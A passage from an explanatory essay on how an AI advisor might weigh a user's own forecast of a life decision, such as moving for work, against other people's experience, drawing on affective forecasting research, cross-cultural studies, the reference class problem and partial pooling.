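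This calculation works only if the effect at each value is the same in both countries, which requires the move to work through the same mechanism. In the first country, dependent parents may mainly need someone nearby to cook and drive them to the doctor, so the child's departure hurts them and the child feels guilty. In the second, a cousin may live next door, and the parents' main problem may be paying school fees and hospital bills. A child who moves away and sends money home would solve that problem, and could feel proud instead of guilty. Both surveys would record "dependent parents", even though moving would lower wellbeing in the first country and raise it in the second.

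The act itself also has to be similar across countries. A German who moves for work may be two hours from home by train and covered by health insurance in both cities. A Kenyan whose move a survey would code the same way might face a night on a bus and have to find a new clinic.

Finally, the original study must include enough people like those in the new country. If only 3 of 200 German movers supported their parents, the study can barely estimate the effect for that group, however precise its overall average is. Adding 5,000 more Germans whose parents live comfortably on pensions would hardly improve that estimate, but adding 200 Kenyans might improve it a lot. Where some local data exist, an adviser can use partial pooling, which takes a weighted average of local results and results from elsewhere.

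Researchers rarely know all the modifiers in advance, but they can test a guess. If dependent parents explain why moving works out differently in Germany and Kenya, then moving should have similar effects on Germans and Kenyans who have dependent parents, and the same calculation should predict the result in a third country, say Indonesia, before anyone looks at the data. If the prediction fails, either something else is modifying the effect or the mechanism differs. The Global Flourishing Study covers enough countries to try this with marriage, work and religious attendance, though so many people have dropped out in several of them that the test would be weak there.

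## Weighing a person's own forecast against other people's experience

Someone who asks an AI assistant about a move has usually imagined it already. The Nairobi user may expect to be lonely in the new city, or proud and free of money worries. Either expectation is an *affective forecast*, a prediction of how a future event will feel. The user knows things about their own life that no survey records, so the assistant has good reason to consider their forecast. But psychologists have found that these forecasts often err in the same direction, and some of them argue that a stranger who has lived through the event is a better guide than one's own imagination.

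### The impact bias and its causes

Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, describe an *impact bias*, meaning that people overestimate how intensely and how long an event will affect their feelings. They propose two causes. People think only of the event and forget how much else will occupy them (*focalism*), and they don't realise how quickly they will make sense of what happened and recover from it, especially if it was bad (*unforeseen adaptation*).

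*Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) summarises the classic study of focalism, by Wilson, Gilbert and others in 2000, before criticising the usual method. Students who were college football fans predicted how happy they would be in general in the days after their team won or lost an important game, and later reported how happy they actually were. The game's result affected their happiness less than they had predicted. They had also overestimated how much they would think about the game, and this statistically accounted for the error in predicted happiness. Some students first filled in a detailed diary of how they expected to spend the days afterwards, with time for classes, meals and friends. Their forecasts were less extreme than the others', but still too extreme.

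People make similar mistakes about places. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022), a review for the Happier Lives Institute, reports a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. Students in California and the American Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, at roughly 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5, but both groups expected Californians to score about 0.6 points higher. Californians did like their weather more, but weather mattered much less to their lives as a whole than either group supposed. In another study, students waiting for a random dormitory assignment gave too much weight to the buildings, which differed a lot, and too little to social life, which differed less. The Nairobi user could easily do the same with two job offers, since salaries are easier to compare than future colleagues.

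Kidney dialysis is a good example of unforeseen adaptation. In a 2005 study that Coleman cites, dialysis patients' mood averaged 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, and healthy people's averaged 0.8. The healthy people thought their mood would be −0.4 if they were on dialysis. The patients also overestimated the difference. They thought their mood would be 1.2 if they were healthy, although most had presumably been healthy once.

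Forecasts like these tend to get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. Kidney transplant patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100, and a year later they reported a rise of 15. They were right to expect an improvement, so an adviser who told them to ignore their forecast would have misled them.

### Whether the question creates the bias

Levine and colleagues suspected that researchers were asking people to predict one thing and then measuring another. In a typical study, participants imagine an event and answer "In general, how happy will you feel?" Having just pictured the event, they may think the question means how happy they will feel *about it*. Weeks later the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. This differs from focalism, in which people understand the question but answer it wrongly.

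People's everyday feelings can differ greatly from their feelings about a particular event. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their everyday feelings were no different afterwards, but when asked about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

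Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked 394 American students how happy they would feel if Barack Obama won. Half predicted their happiness in general and half their happiness about the result, on a scale from 1 to 9. Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 under either wording, and John McCain's supporters about 3. After the election, the researchers again asked some students about their happiness in general and others about their happiness with the result. Both groups had exaggerated how the result would affect their general happiness, McCain's supporters by nearly one and a half standard deviations. When asked about the result itself, McCain's supporters were about as happy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier.

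Predictions correlated at 0.89 with later feelings about the result, but only at 0.30 with later general happiness. Part of the 0.89 must come from combining two camps that felt differently about Obama, so it overstates how well people within each camp predicted their own feelings.

In a second study, between 75% and 81% of students who answered the general question said they had thought it was about the election. These students predicted more happiness than those who had read it correctly. In a later study of exam grades, the researchers tried to prevent this confusion by first asking students how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. Students who were asked these questions first predicted a general happiness of 7.38 after a better grade than expected, compared with 8.44 for the rest, and 5.14 after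 a disappointing grade, compared with 4.33.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis of earlier studies left out contrary studies, misclassified or miscoded others, and merged conditions designed to have opposite effects. They also thought focalism could explain the new experiments, because people who expect an event to affect them strongly might be more likely to read the question as being about that event.

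Levine, Lench and colleagues tested this explanation in their reply, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), and found that students who considered the election more important were no more likely to misread the question. The dispute over the meta-analysis is harder to settle. For specific questions asked immediately after an event, Levine and colleagues had found an average bias of practically zero (−0.01 standard deviations). Wilson and Gilbert recoded several studies and got 0.50, or 0.35 when they dropped the contested ones. Only seven studies fell into this category, so a few coding decisions could change the result.

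One of the disputed studies was an early one by Gilbert. People who read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death expected to feel worse after reading the full story than its actual readers did. But those readers had answered questions about how well written the story was before they rated their feelings. Levine and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied what happened before readers rated how bad they felt on a nine-point scale. Forecasters predicted 4.92. Readers reported 4.33 immediately after the story, 3.41 after answering the questions about the writing, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video. The forecast was higher than the immediate rating, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was much further from how readers felt after the video.

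### Which part of the bias survives

*When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a preregistered test of this dispute, since the researchers posted their hypotheses before collecting the data. But they weren't repeating one of the original experiments, and Lench and Levine had already taken part in the argument. They followed 643 students waiting for exam grades and 706 Americans through the 2016 election. People were fairly accurate about how intensely they would feel about the result. They were worse at predicting how often they would feel that way and how much the result would affect their mood, and their overestimates of its effect on mood grew as time passed.

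Further experiments in the same paper suggest that these errors have different causes. People misjudged how intense a feeling would be when the event's importance to them changed, and they misjudged how often they would have the feeling when they thought about the event more or less often than expected.

People predict their feelings on ordinary days more accurately than the classic studies suggest. Moeck and colleagues describe two studies in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*. In one, 209 people predicted how they would feel the next day and over the coming week, then rated their feelings nine times a day. In the other, 69 people made daily predictions about an unpleasant event they expected. Participants could tell which days and events would feel better or worse than usual, and made only small errors in predicting how good or bad they would feel.

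*Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021) asked 295 people in Belgium to choose a personal event that was due in four weeks and almost certain to happen, such as signing for a house or giving relatives bad medical news. They rated how they expected to feel on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), then rated how they actually felt within hours of the event. The average prediction was 6.99 and the average reported feeling was 7.49. Christophe and Hansenne interpret this as people underestimating the intensity of their feelings, particularly about negative events. But on this scale, a higher score than predicted after a negative event means that it felt less bad than expected, which is consistent with the impact bias, so only the positive events contradict that bias.

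The claim that has held up best is that people overestimate how often an event will come to mind and how much it will change their general mood, especially long afterwards. If the Nairobi user says "I'll miss my parents badly when I think of them", that is probably right. "I'll be miserable there" is more doubtful, because the user's mood from day to day will also depend on work, friends and errands.

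But this evidence comes mostly from elections and exams, which are over in a day, while living alone is ongoing. Coleman suspects that people adapt less to conditions that keep drawing their attention, such as chronic pain and mental illness, and may underestimate how much these conditions matter over time. An adviser who assumed that people adapt to everything could dismiss a well-founded fear of loneliness.

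### Asking someone who has been there

A *surrogate* is someone who has already lived through an event and whose report helps predict another person's reaction. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested whether such reports improve predictions among American undergraduates. In the first experiment, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile. Others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their predictions were more accurate. In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, and again predictions were more accurate when based on a surrogate's reaction than on information about the event.

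About three-quarters of the participants thought that information about the event would help them more than another person's experience of it. *Pleasure by Proxy*, Lambert's Harvard Magazine article based on an interview with Gilbert, reports that both groups of women still wanted the profile and photograph for their next date.

A surrogate's report can be useful because it reflects parts of the experience that others would not think to imagine. In an earlier experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people received a prize and then had to do a tedious task. Others who knew what the prize was predicted the recipients' feelings badly, apparently because they imagined the prize and underestimated the tedium. Those who knew only how one earlier participant had felt predicted well, since that person's rating already took the tedium into account. Similarly, if someone has moved to the Nairobi user's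 new city, their report of how they feel there reflects its rents and traffic, even if they don't mention them.

Gilbert argues more broadly that people are much more alike than they think. In the interview, he points out that everyone prefers ice cream to gall-bladder surgery, and guesses that two people chosen at random would rank all human experiences in nearly the same order. He concedes that other people's experience is a poor guide where reactions vary widely, but thinks such cases are rare.

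Choices between close options may be rare among all possible experiences, but they are common among the questions people bring to an adviser. People ask about jobs, marriages and moves because the options are close, and in such cases a difference between two people can reverse the answer. The surrogates in these experiments were also fellow students, whom Gilbert and colleagues call neighbours in the participants' social network. Surrogates and participants dated the same man in the same setting, and probably had similar ideas of what a good date was. The experiments therefore show that a peer's reaction can predict someone's experience better than a description can, but they don't show that a Dane's reaction to moving can predict a Kenyan's experience better than the Kenyan's own forecast.

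Gilbert trusts what people say about how they feel now, but not what they remember about how they felt last year. After their operation, for example, the transplant patients remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time. A mover who looks back after five years may similarly exaggerate how much the move helped.

### What people do with a surrogate's report

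Outside the laboratory, people almost always know something about the event as well. *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) reports five studies of this situation. In the first, 591 people, nearly all students at British universities, imagined being diagnosed with a medical condition and predicted their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. One group learned that the condition was kidney disease and read about what dialysis involves. A second group learned only that ten people who had lived with the condition for at least a year rated their happiness 6.5 on average, a real figure from kidney patients. A third group got both the description and the rating.

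Those who had only the description of dialysis predicted 3.83, those who had only the patients' rating predicted 5.69, and those who had both predicted 4.36. If 6.5 is the right answer, predictions based on the rating alone were about 70% closer to it than those based on the description alone, but predictions based on both were only about 20% closer.

In the third study, the researchers replaced kidney disease with an invented illness, "piciloma", so that nobody could have heard of it. They also invented the surrogates' ratings.

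| Surrogates' rating | Prediction without a description | Prediction with a description |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.95 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 4.78 | 5.01 |
| 7 | 5.85 | 5.42 |

Raising the surrogates' rating by 4 points raised predictions by 1.9 points among people without a description, but by only 0.8 among people who had one. Increasing the number of surrogates from 10 to 1,000 made no difference, and a longer response scale didn't help either. An assistant therefore can't expect users to take its figures more seriously because they come from a larger survey. In the second study, people shown an invented rating of 2.5 for kidney disease predicted less happiness than those who had read only the description, so an assistant that makes up or misapplies an average can make someone's forecast worse.

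Walsh and Ayton say that people "inappropriately discounted" the surrogates' experience. But none of their participants developed the disease, so nobody knows how they would have felt. The researchers judged accuracy by the patients' own average, explicitly assuming that participants would react to kidney disease as the patients had. This is reasonable for an average British student if British patients supplied the rating, though the rating leaves out patients who died within the year. Across cultures, however, that similarity is what is in question. A Kenyan might doubt a British patient's rating because dialysis is hard to afford in Kenya. That doubt would count as bias under this design, even though it might be entirely right.

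The studies support giving people both kinds of information. Walsh and Ayton suggest that job applicants could hear how satisfied a company's employees are as well as what the job involves, an approach that would suit the Nairobi user. They leave open whether people would pay more attention to surrogates who resembled them.

### Forecasts across cultures

If the impact bias comes partly from thinking only of the event, people who habitually consider the wider context should show less of it. *Cultural differences in affective forecasting* (Lam, Buehler and colleagues, 2005) tested this by comparing Canadians of European descent with East Asians, whom earlier research had found to think more about context. *Cultural differences in holism, focalism and affective forecasting* (Lam, 2004), a master's thesis, describes two experiments. In the first, people predicted on a cold day how happy they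 would be when the temperature first reached 20°C, and a comparable group reported their happiness when it did. In the second, people named a positive event they were expecting and predicted how happy they would be two weeks later if it happened, then reported how happy they were.

In both experiments, the Euro-Canadians predicted significantly more happiness than they or their counterparts experienced, and the East Asians did not. The groups ended up about equally happy, so the difference was in their expectations. The East Asians had focused less on the event, which statistically accounted for the cultural difference. When Lam and colleagues led Euro-Canadians to think more broadly in a third experiment, their forecasts were as moderate as the East Asians'.

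These results concern only positive events, and an adviser hears at least as much about feared ones. Participants' scores on several holistic-thinking questionnaires did not predict how narrowly they focused or what they forecast, so the proposed link to a general style of thought is weak. The findings of Levine and colleagues suggest another possible explanation. If East Asians more often took a question about happiness to be about their life in general, they would give more moderate answers without predicting their feelings any better.

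People can also misjudge how satisfied others are. In *Discrepancies Between Predicted and Actual Happiness of Others*, Sung, Suh and Chun (2007) asked 1,429 residents of two Korean cities, Seoul and the smaller Chuncheon, known for its natural surroundings, to rate their own satisfaction from 1 to 7 and to guess that of people in the other city. Chuncheon residents overestimated Seoul residents' satisfaction with shopping and culture (5.31, compared with an actual 4.72) and with work (4.54, compared with 4.04). Seoul residents overestimated Chuncheon residents' satisfaction with their pace of life (4.72, compared with 4.28). Both groups' guesses implied that shopping and culture mattered to overall satisfaction in the other city, but residents' own ratings showed no significant link in either city.

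Koreans evidently show focalism too, at least about other people's lives. But their guesses about overall satisfaction were off by less than 0.2 points in both directions, a much smaller error than the Californians and Midwesterners made, even allowing for the shorter scale. Since participants didn't predict their own feelings, the study doesn't directly contradict Lam and colleagues. For someone thinking of moving to a capital city, the most useful finding may be that Seoul's residents were slightly less satisfied with their lives than Chuncheon's.

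Later work on relationships fits the original pattern better. Yap, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting the Current Salient Relational Situations Into the Past and Future*, asked Euro-Canadian and Chinese students to recall a recent occasion when someone close had made them feel either loved or hurt, and then to list things they expected that person to do. Among the Canadians, 7% of these expectations were negative after a happy memory and 45% after a painful one. Among the Chinese students, the figures were 3% and 23%. Recent events affected both groups' forecasts, but they affected the Canadians' more. The researchers didn't check whether the expectations came true, so the Canadians may have overreacted or the Chinese students may have been too forgiving. They also excluded about 30% of the Chinese participants for not following the instructions, compared with 10% of the Canadians,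 which could have affected the comparison.

People who forecast equally well may still use their forecasts differently. Falk studied this in a 2007 thesis, *The value of predicted enjoyment*, and again in a 2010 article with Elizabeth Dunn and Ara Norenzayan. In the thesis, North Americans and East Asians chose between an enjoyable but useless activity and a useful but unenjoyable one. Two further studies compared how much students expected to enjoy hypothetical university courses with how likely they were to take them. Expected enjoyment influenced the East Asians' choices less, though it still mattered. Correcting a forecast of enjoyment may therefore have little effect on the decision of a user who gives enjoyment less weight, particularly one who is thinking of taking the job to pay for a father's treatment.

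The same event can also feel different to different people. *Pleasurable Surprises* (Valenzuela, Mellers and Strebel, 2010) found that an unexpected gift gave East Asians less pleasure than it gave Westerners, but more if they attributed it to good luck. A forecast based on the other group's experience would have been wrong for either group, and whether it was too high or too low would have depended on how the East Asians explained the gift.

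These studies either compare East Asians with people of European descent in North America, or with Westerners more broadly, or look at Koreans alone. None includes people from Africa, South Asia, the Middle East or Latin America. They give no basis for guessing whether a Kenyan would focus on a single event, as the Euro-Canadians did, or think of the surrounding circumstances, as the East Asians did.

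### When correcting a forecast makes it worse

Suppose people's forecasts of their life satisfaction after a move have a shared bias b and a random error with standard deviation s. The average squared error is then b² + s². The same formula applies if a surrogate group's average is used as the forecast, but b is then the difference between that average and the average for people like the user, and s is the standard deviation of life satisfaction among people like the user.

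In an invented example, some users overestimate their future satisfaction by 0.8 points and others have no bias. Both groups' forecasts also have random errors of 1.0 points. Movers similar to the user match the average outcome for people like the user, and movers from abroad score 0.7 points higher. Individuals vary around their group's average by 1.2 points. The table shows each prediction's average squared error, so lower is better.

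| Prediction used | User overestimates by 0.8 | User has no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Own forecast | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Own forecast minus 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Average of similar movers | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Average of movers from abroad | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Halfway between own forecast and similar movers | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Halfway between own forecast and movers from abroad | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Subtracting 0.8 from everybody's forecast harms the unbiased users as much as it helps the biased ones. If Lam and colleagues are right, an assistant that learned its correction from Euro-Canadians would do this harm to East Asians who were looking forward to something. Combining the user's forecast with other people's outcomes is much safer, because it works reasonably well whether or not the user is biased. This assumes that the random errors in people's forecasts are unrelated to how they differ from other movers.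 By this standard, Walsh and Ayton's participants had reason to mix the two sources, though those who had read a description probably gave the surrogates too little weight.

The advantage disappears if the surrogates are too different from the user. In this example, once the foreign movers' average is more than about 1.2 points too high, the user's own forecast does better than the halfway figure. Kenya and Sweden differ by more than twice that on Gallup's ladder question, so an adviser shouldn't use the satisfaction level that Swedish movers report as a forecast for a Kenyan. The change they reported after moving may be more useful, if there is reason to think it transfers. An adviser who can't tell whose outcomes to use has less reason to overrule the user.

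An adviser has the most reason to doubt a forecast when a user predicts their general mood months after a single event, or says a relationship is hopeless the day after a quarrel. The doubt should grow if similar people who lived through the event report something different. The adviser has much less reason to doubt when the user predicts how a specific moment or a familiar kind of day will feel, or when the only evidence of bias comes from a population unlike theirs.

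An assistant can ask questions that improve a user's forecast without assuming that the user is biased. The diary helped the football fans because it made them think about the rest of their week, and someone who had already done so would have had little to correct. *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors* likewise describes an exercise that reduced the bias more for some people than for others. For health conditions, Walsh and Ayton cite research in which drawing attention to adaptation worked better than broadening people's focus. An assistant could ask the Nairobi user to describe an ordinary Tuesday in the new city, from the journey to work to the evening, and to say which parts would still bother them after a year. If the user still expects the evenings to be unbearable, the assistant has learned something about them that it couldn't learn from the movers' average.

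## Choosing whose experience to use for a given user

Before an adviser can compare the Nairobi user's forecast with the movers' average, it has to decide which movers to include. The user is a 29-year-old Kenyan who lives in a city and has ageing parents, and may also be a Catholic or an accountant. People in all these groups have moved for work, and the moves may have gone well in some groups and badly in others.

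### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. We can classify any event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Critics usually treat the problem as a defect of frequentism, the theory that a probability is a proportion within some group. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that rival theories either have their own versions of the problem or avoid it but give little guidance about what to believe or do.

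Hájek's partial remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. On this view, the chance that the user will be happier after moving is always relative to a description of the user, so there is one chance given that the user is Kenyan and another given that the user is a Kenyan with ageing parents. He concedes that this leaves the practical problem unsolved, because the user still has to act on one of these numbers.

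Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a puzzle about a rodeo where most of the crowd got in without paying. Alfred was the only person there who was both a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The share who failed to pay was 99% in the whole crowd, 33% among the Canadians and 10% among the former Boy Scouts. All three figures are correct, but they don't show which one to use when judging whether Alfred paid.

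The narrowest group that matches a user may be too small to give a useful estimate, because groups shrink quickly as characteristics are added. If a survey has followed 10,000 movers and each of ten yes-or-no characteristics halves the remaining group, only about ten people will match the user on all ten. If their ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of their average is about 0.6, far too large to detect an effect of a few tenths of a point.

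### Five populations to learn from

The case for using everyone on earth is that people are much alike and large samples give precise averages. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compares people of different genders, ages, incomes, education levels, religions and countries on 22 psychological variables. On average, 93% of two groups' responses overlapped. But those variables include things like moral attitudes, not how choices affect people, and in practice "everyone" means whoever researchers have managed to follow. A worldwide average is also misleading where an effect reverses, as the gap between married and single people does in India and Tanzania.

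Compatriots share laws, prices, hospitals and often ways of answering surveys. The same comparison found that countries differed from each other more than the other kinds of group did, which is a reason to take nationality seriously. But it is hard to find enough compatriots who made the choice the user is considering. If 3% of a national sample of 1,000 moved for work last year, the adviser has 30 people to learn from.

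Nationality can also mislead, because people within a country differ widely. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies of mostly work-related cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. They suggest it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes. This is compatible with the finding that countries differ more than other groups, since country can be the most informative single label and still leave most differences unexplained.

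How informative a user's nationality is depends on the subject. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* cites data in which half the variation in the importance people give to religion is between countries, compared with about a fifth for the values Taras and colleagues studied. Nationality should therefore help more with a question about leaving a church than with one about working for a strict boss.

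People who share the user's values or religion might be a better match than people from the user's country. Two people who believe that a child's first duty is to their parents may feel the same guilt about leaving them, wherever they live. To use this group, a survey has to record people's values before they make the choice, because they may adjust what they value to fit what they did.

A shared religion can have different effects depending on how common it is in a place. *Relationships Among Belief in God, Well-Being, and Social Capital* cites earlier research in which the link between religiosity and wellbeing varied with how normal belief was in a country. In *The Effect of Religiosity on Life Satisfaction in a Secularized Context*, ten Kate, de Koster and van der Waal (2017) found significantly lower life satisfaction among Muslims in a survey of 5,312 people in the Netherlands, a highly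 secular country. A shared faith alone is not enough reason to expect a Muslim in Mombasa to feel as Dutch Muslims do.

Media use may matter too. *Religious activities, modern media use, and subjective wellbeing* (Wu, Dai and Li, 2026) compared 4,805 people in China with 21,950 in Europe. The positive link between religious activity and wellbeing was stronger among heavier media users in China but weaker among those in Europe.

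The best evidence for using the experience of people in the same circumstances as the user, wherever they live, comes from economics. In *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, Meager (2015) combined household records from seven randomised trials of microcredit, or small loans to poor people, in different countries. Almost all the variation in effects between sites came from the 27% of households that already ran a business. Effects on the other households were similar across sites, so an adviser would want to ask whether a user runs a business before asking where they live. However, the trials measured outcomes such as profits and spending, not happiness.

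Matching users with people in similar circumstances requires individual records from every country and some idea of which circumstances matter. It misleads when the same circumstance affects people differently. Wu and colleagues cite a Turkish study in which compulsory schooling raised women's wellbeing, while higher education raised men's expectations and left them less happy when those expectations were not met. An adviser that matched people on education alone would average the effects for men and women.

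The last option is to use the user's own past experience, which is the only evidence entirely about the user. A pattern that holds across a group may not hold for every member. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes research in which people who felt more fear also avoided more things, but in some individuals fear and avoidance were not linked from one moment to the next, and a few approached things more when they were afraid.

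Happiness seems to vary in a similar way. Emorie Beck and colleagues analysed surveys that had tracked 40,074 people in Germany, Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Australia for up to 33 years in *Towards a personalised happiness approach to capturing change in satisfaction*. They found four groups of roughly equal size, according to UC Davis' *The Secret to Happiness Lies Within You, Or Society — Or Both*. In one group, satisfaction with areas such as work and housing shaped later satisfaction with life. In another, satisfaction with life shaped later satisfaction with those areas, so a better job might do little to make these people happier. The third group showed influence in both directions, and the fourth showed no clear pattern.

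Beck and colleagues found it hard to tell individual patterns from random error even with decades of data, and an assistant usually has only a few conversations. A user's past also doesn't show how they would feel in a situation they have never faced. If the Nairobi user has never lived alone and both parents have always been healthy, a record of happy years is little help in predicting how the user would feel if a parent fell ill 400 kilometres away.

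### Combining local and worldwide evidence

An adviser doesn't have to pick one population and ignore the others, since partial pooling gives each of them some weight. Suppose surveys have estimated how moving for work changes life satisfaction in many countries. Call the worldwide average effect μ, the true effect in Kenya θ, and the estimate from Kenyan data y. True effects spread around μ with a standard deviation of τ, and y misses θ by a sampling error with a standard deviation of s. The adviser's estimate is

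estimate = w × y + (1 − w) × μ

where w is the weight on the local data. If the two sources of error are independent, the expected squared error is

w²s² + (1 − w)²τ²

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when ws² = (1 − w)τ². Solving for w gives

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

So local data deserve more weight when countries really differ (a large τ) and less when the local sample is small (a large s). *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives an equivalent formula, which weights each source by the inverse of its variance.

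Here is the calculation for the Nairobi user, with invented numbers. Worldwide, moving for work raises life satisfaction by 0.20 points on average, and τ is 0.15. The Kenyan estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.20, which is about what a comparison of 200 movers with 200 stayers would give if ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points. Then w = 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.04) = 0.36, and the pooled effect is 0.36 × (−0.10) + 0.64 × 0.20 = +0.09. The estimate is a small loss from the Kenyan data alone and a small gain after pooling.

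The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Weight on Kenyan data | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.36 | +0.09 |
| Four times as many Kenyans (s = 0.10) | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| Countries more alike (τ = 0.05) | 0.06 | +0.18 |
| Countries less alike (τ = 0.40) | 0.80 | −0.04 |

Researchers estimate τ from the data, and it varies greatly between topics. In Meager's microcredit trials, the general result got about 60% of the weight on average, so w was roughly 0.4. In *Bayesian hierarchical analysis of a multifaceted program against extreme poverty* (2021), the general result got only 2% to 7%, so each site's estimate rested almost entirely on its own data. Nobody can know in advance which of these two cases job moves will resemble.

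Pooling also keeps an adviser from reading too much into small samples. Gelman and colleagues reanalyze experiments on coaching for an American university entrance test in eight schools. The separate estimates ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 28, while the pooled estimates ranged from a gain of 5 to a gain of 11. In simulations based on these schools, only 63% of the statistically significant comparisons between separate estimates had the right sign. With pooling, far fewer comparisons reached significance, but 89% of those had the right sign. An adviser that studied countries one at a time would find many national differences that don't exist.

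The standard error s measures only chance variation in who was sampled, so the method doesn't account for selection, such as happier people being more likely to move. This weakness matters a great deal for surveys of life choices. If the Kenyan survey grows from 400 people to 40,000, s shrinks, w approaches 1, and the adviser relies almost entirely on a local figure that may be just as biased as before.

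A model can pull local estimates toward its prediction for groups with similar characteristics, as Gelman and colleagues point out, instead of toward the worldwide average. If movers with dependent parents gain only 0.05 points worldwide, and the Kenyan estimate describes people with dependent parents, then the same weights give an effect of about zero. The most sensible approach is for the adviser to start from the experience of people in the same circumstances anywhere, and move toward that of compatriots as far as the local data justify.

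### Why the right country may say little about the person

The pooled figure of +0.09 is an average for Kenyans, and the user wants to know what will happen to one of them. Suppose the effects of moving on individuals vary with a standard deviation of 0.8, also an invented figure. The pooled average is itself uncertain by about 0.12. If effects follow a bell curve, the chance that this user gains is

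Φ(0.09 / √(0.8² + 0.12²)) ≈ 55%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. An adviser that used only the Kenyan estimate would put the chance at about 45%, and one that used only the worldwide average at about 60%. All the work of choosing between the two populations has moved the answer by 15 percentage points, and every version is close to a coin toss.

Differences between people matter much more here. Someone one standard deviation above the average gains about 0.9 points, and someone equally far below it loses about 0.7. An adviser would do better to find out what separates these two people than to refine the national average. But the standard deviation, 0.8, is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because we can't observe the same person's wellbeing both after moving and after staying.

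Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics can't settle which number is right for one person, but they argue that the problem shrinks when an adviser makes many predictions. Suppose a model trained on compatriots' experience gives a large group of users a 45% chance of gaining, while a model trained on the experience of people in similar circumstances gives them 60%. Developers can then check what share of those users gained. That share can't be close to both figures, so at least one model is wrong about the group, and correcting that model makes it more accurate overall. Repeating this brings the models to near agreement on nearly everyone.

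They estimate, ignoring constant factors, that about 34,000 outcomes would bring the predictions of two fairly accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people. The same formula gives about 54,000 for models no better than a coin toss, which is closer to the situation here. A service with millions of users could collect that many if enough of them answered a follow-up question. Even then, two models that agree on almost everyone may both be wrong about the Nairobi user.

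### Migrants

For a user who has migrated, such as a Kenyan nurse in London, the evidence favours using the experience of people in the country where the user lives now. The 2018 World Happiness Report ranked 117 countries by the happiness of their immigrants and got almost the same order as for everyone else. What Works Wellbeing gives the correlation between immigrants' and locals' average life evaluations as 0.96. *Migration as a Test of the Happiness Set Point Hypothesis* (Helliwell, Bonikowska and Shiplett, 2016) found that immigrants to Canada rated their lives more like other Canadians than like people in their countries of origin.

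Immigrants' country of origin still leaves what the World Happiness Report calls a "footprint" of 10% to 25%, meaning that their average rating differs from the host country's by that share of the gap between the two countries. Applied to the 2026 ladder averages of 4.67 for Kenya and 6.69 for Britain, that would put Kenyan immigrants in Britain at about 6.2 to 6.5. This is a guess about their average rating, and it doesn't show how emigrating affected them, because people who emigrate usually differ from those who stay.

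Immigrants can also do worse than locals for reasons that a footprint doesn't capture. In *Who thrives in Canada?*, a study of 8,063 adults, racialised immigrants (those from ethnic minorities) averaged 6.6 on the ladder, compared with 7.2 for Canadian-born people who were not racialised. A British study, *The wellbeing gap between immigrants and natives*, found that British identity, attachment to the neighbourhood and local friendships accounted for much of the gap that remained after economic differences. If the nurse asks whether to change hospitals, the most useful reports would come from earlier migrants who have built similar lives in Britain.

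Migrants' standards may also rise gradually. Martijn Hendriks, who studied migrants' happiness with Gallup data, suggests that they may become less satisfied with their income as they start comparing it with richer locals' income, so reports from recent arrivals and long-settled migrants aren't interchangeable.

Migration within a country seems to follow a similar pattern. According to the World Happiness Report, the happiness of people who move from the countryside to cities in China shifts toward the urban average but remains below it. An adviser shouldn't tell the Nairobi user to expect to be as happy as the new city's long-term residents say they are.

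### Minorities and dissenters

A national sample provides little information about small groups. If 2% of a country belongs to a religious minority, a survey of 1,000 people will include about 20 of its members, perhaps only one of whom recently moved for work. An adviser that uses the national average will describe the majority's experience to members of that minority.

Guessing from a visible characteristic is worse. Roth and Tolbert recall how a woman at a Washington club handed her coat check to John Hope Franklin, a Black historian, and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, and few of its members were. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, so she relied on his race when she had better evidence. An assistant would make the same mistake if it inferred from a user's name that they must want to live near their parents, when the user had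 just written that they didn't.

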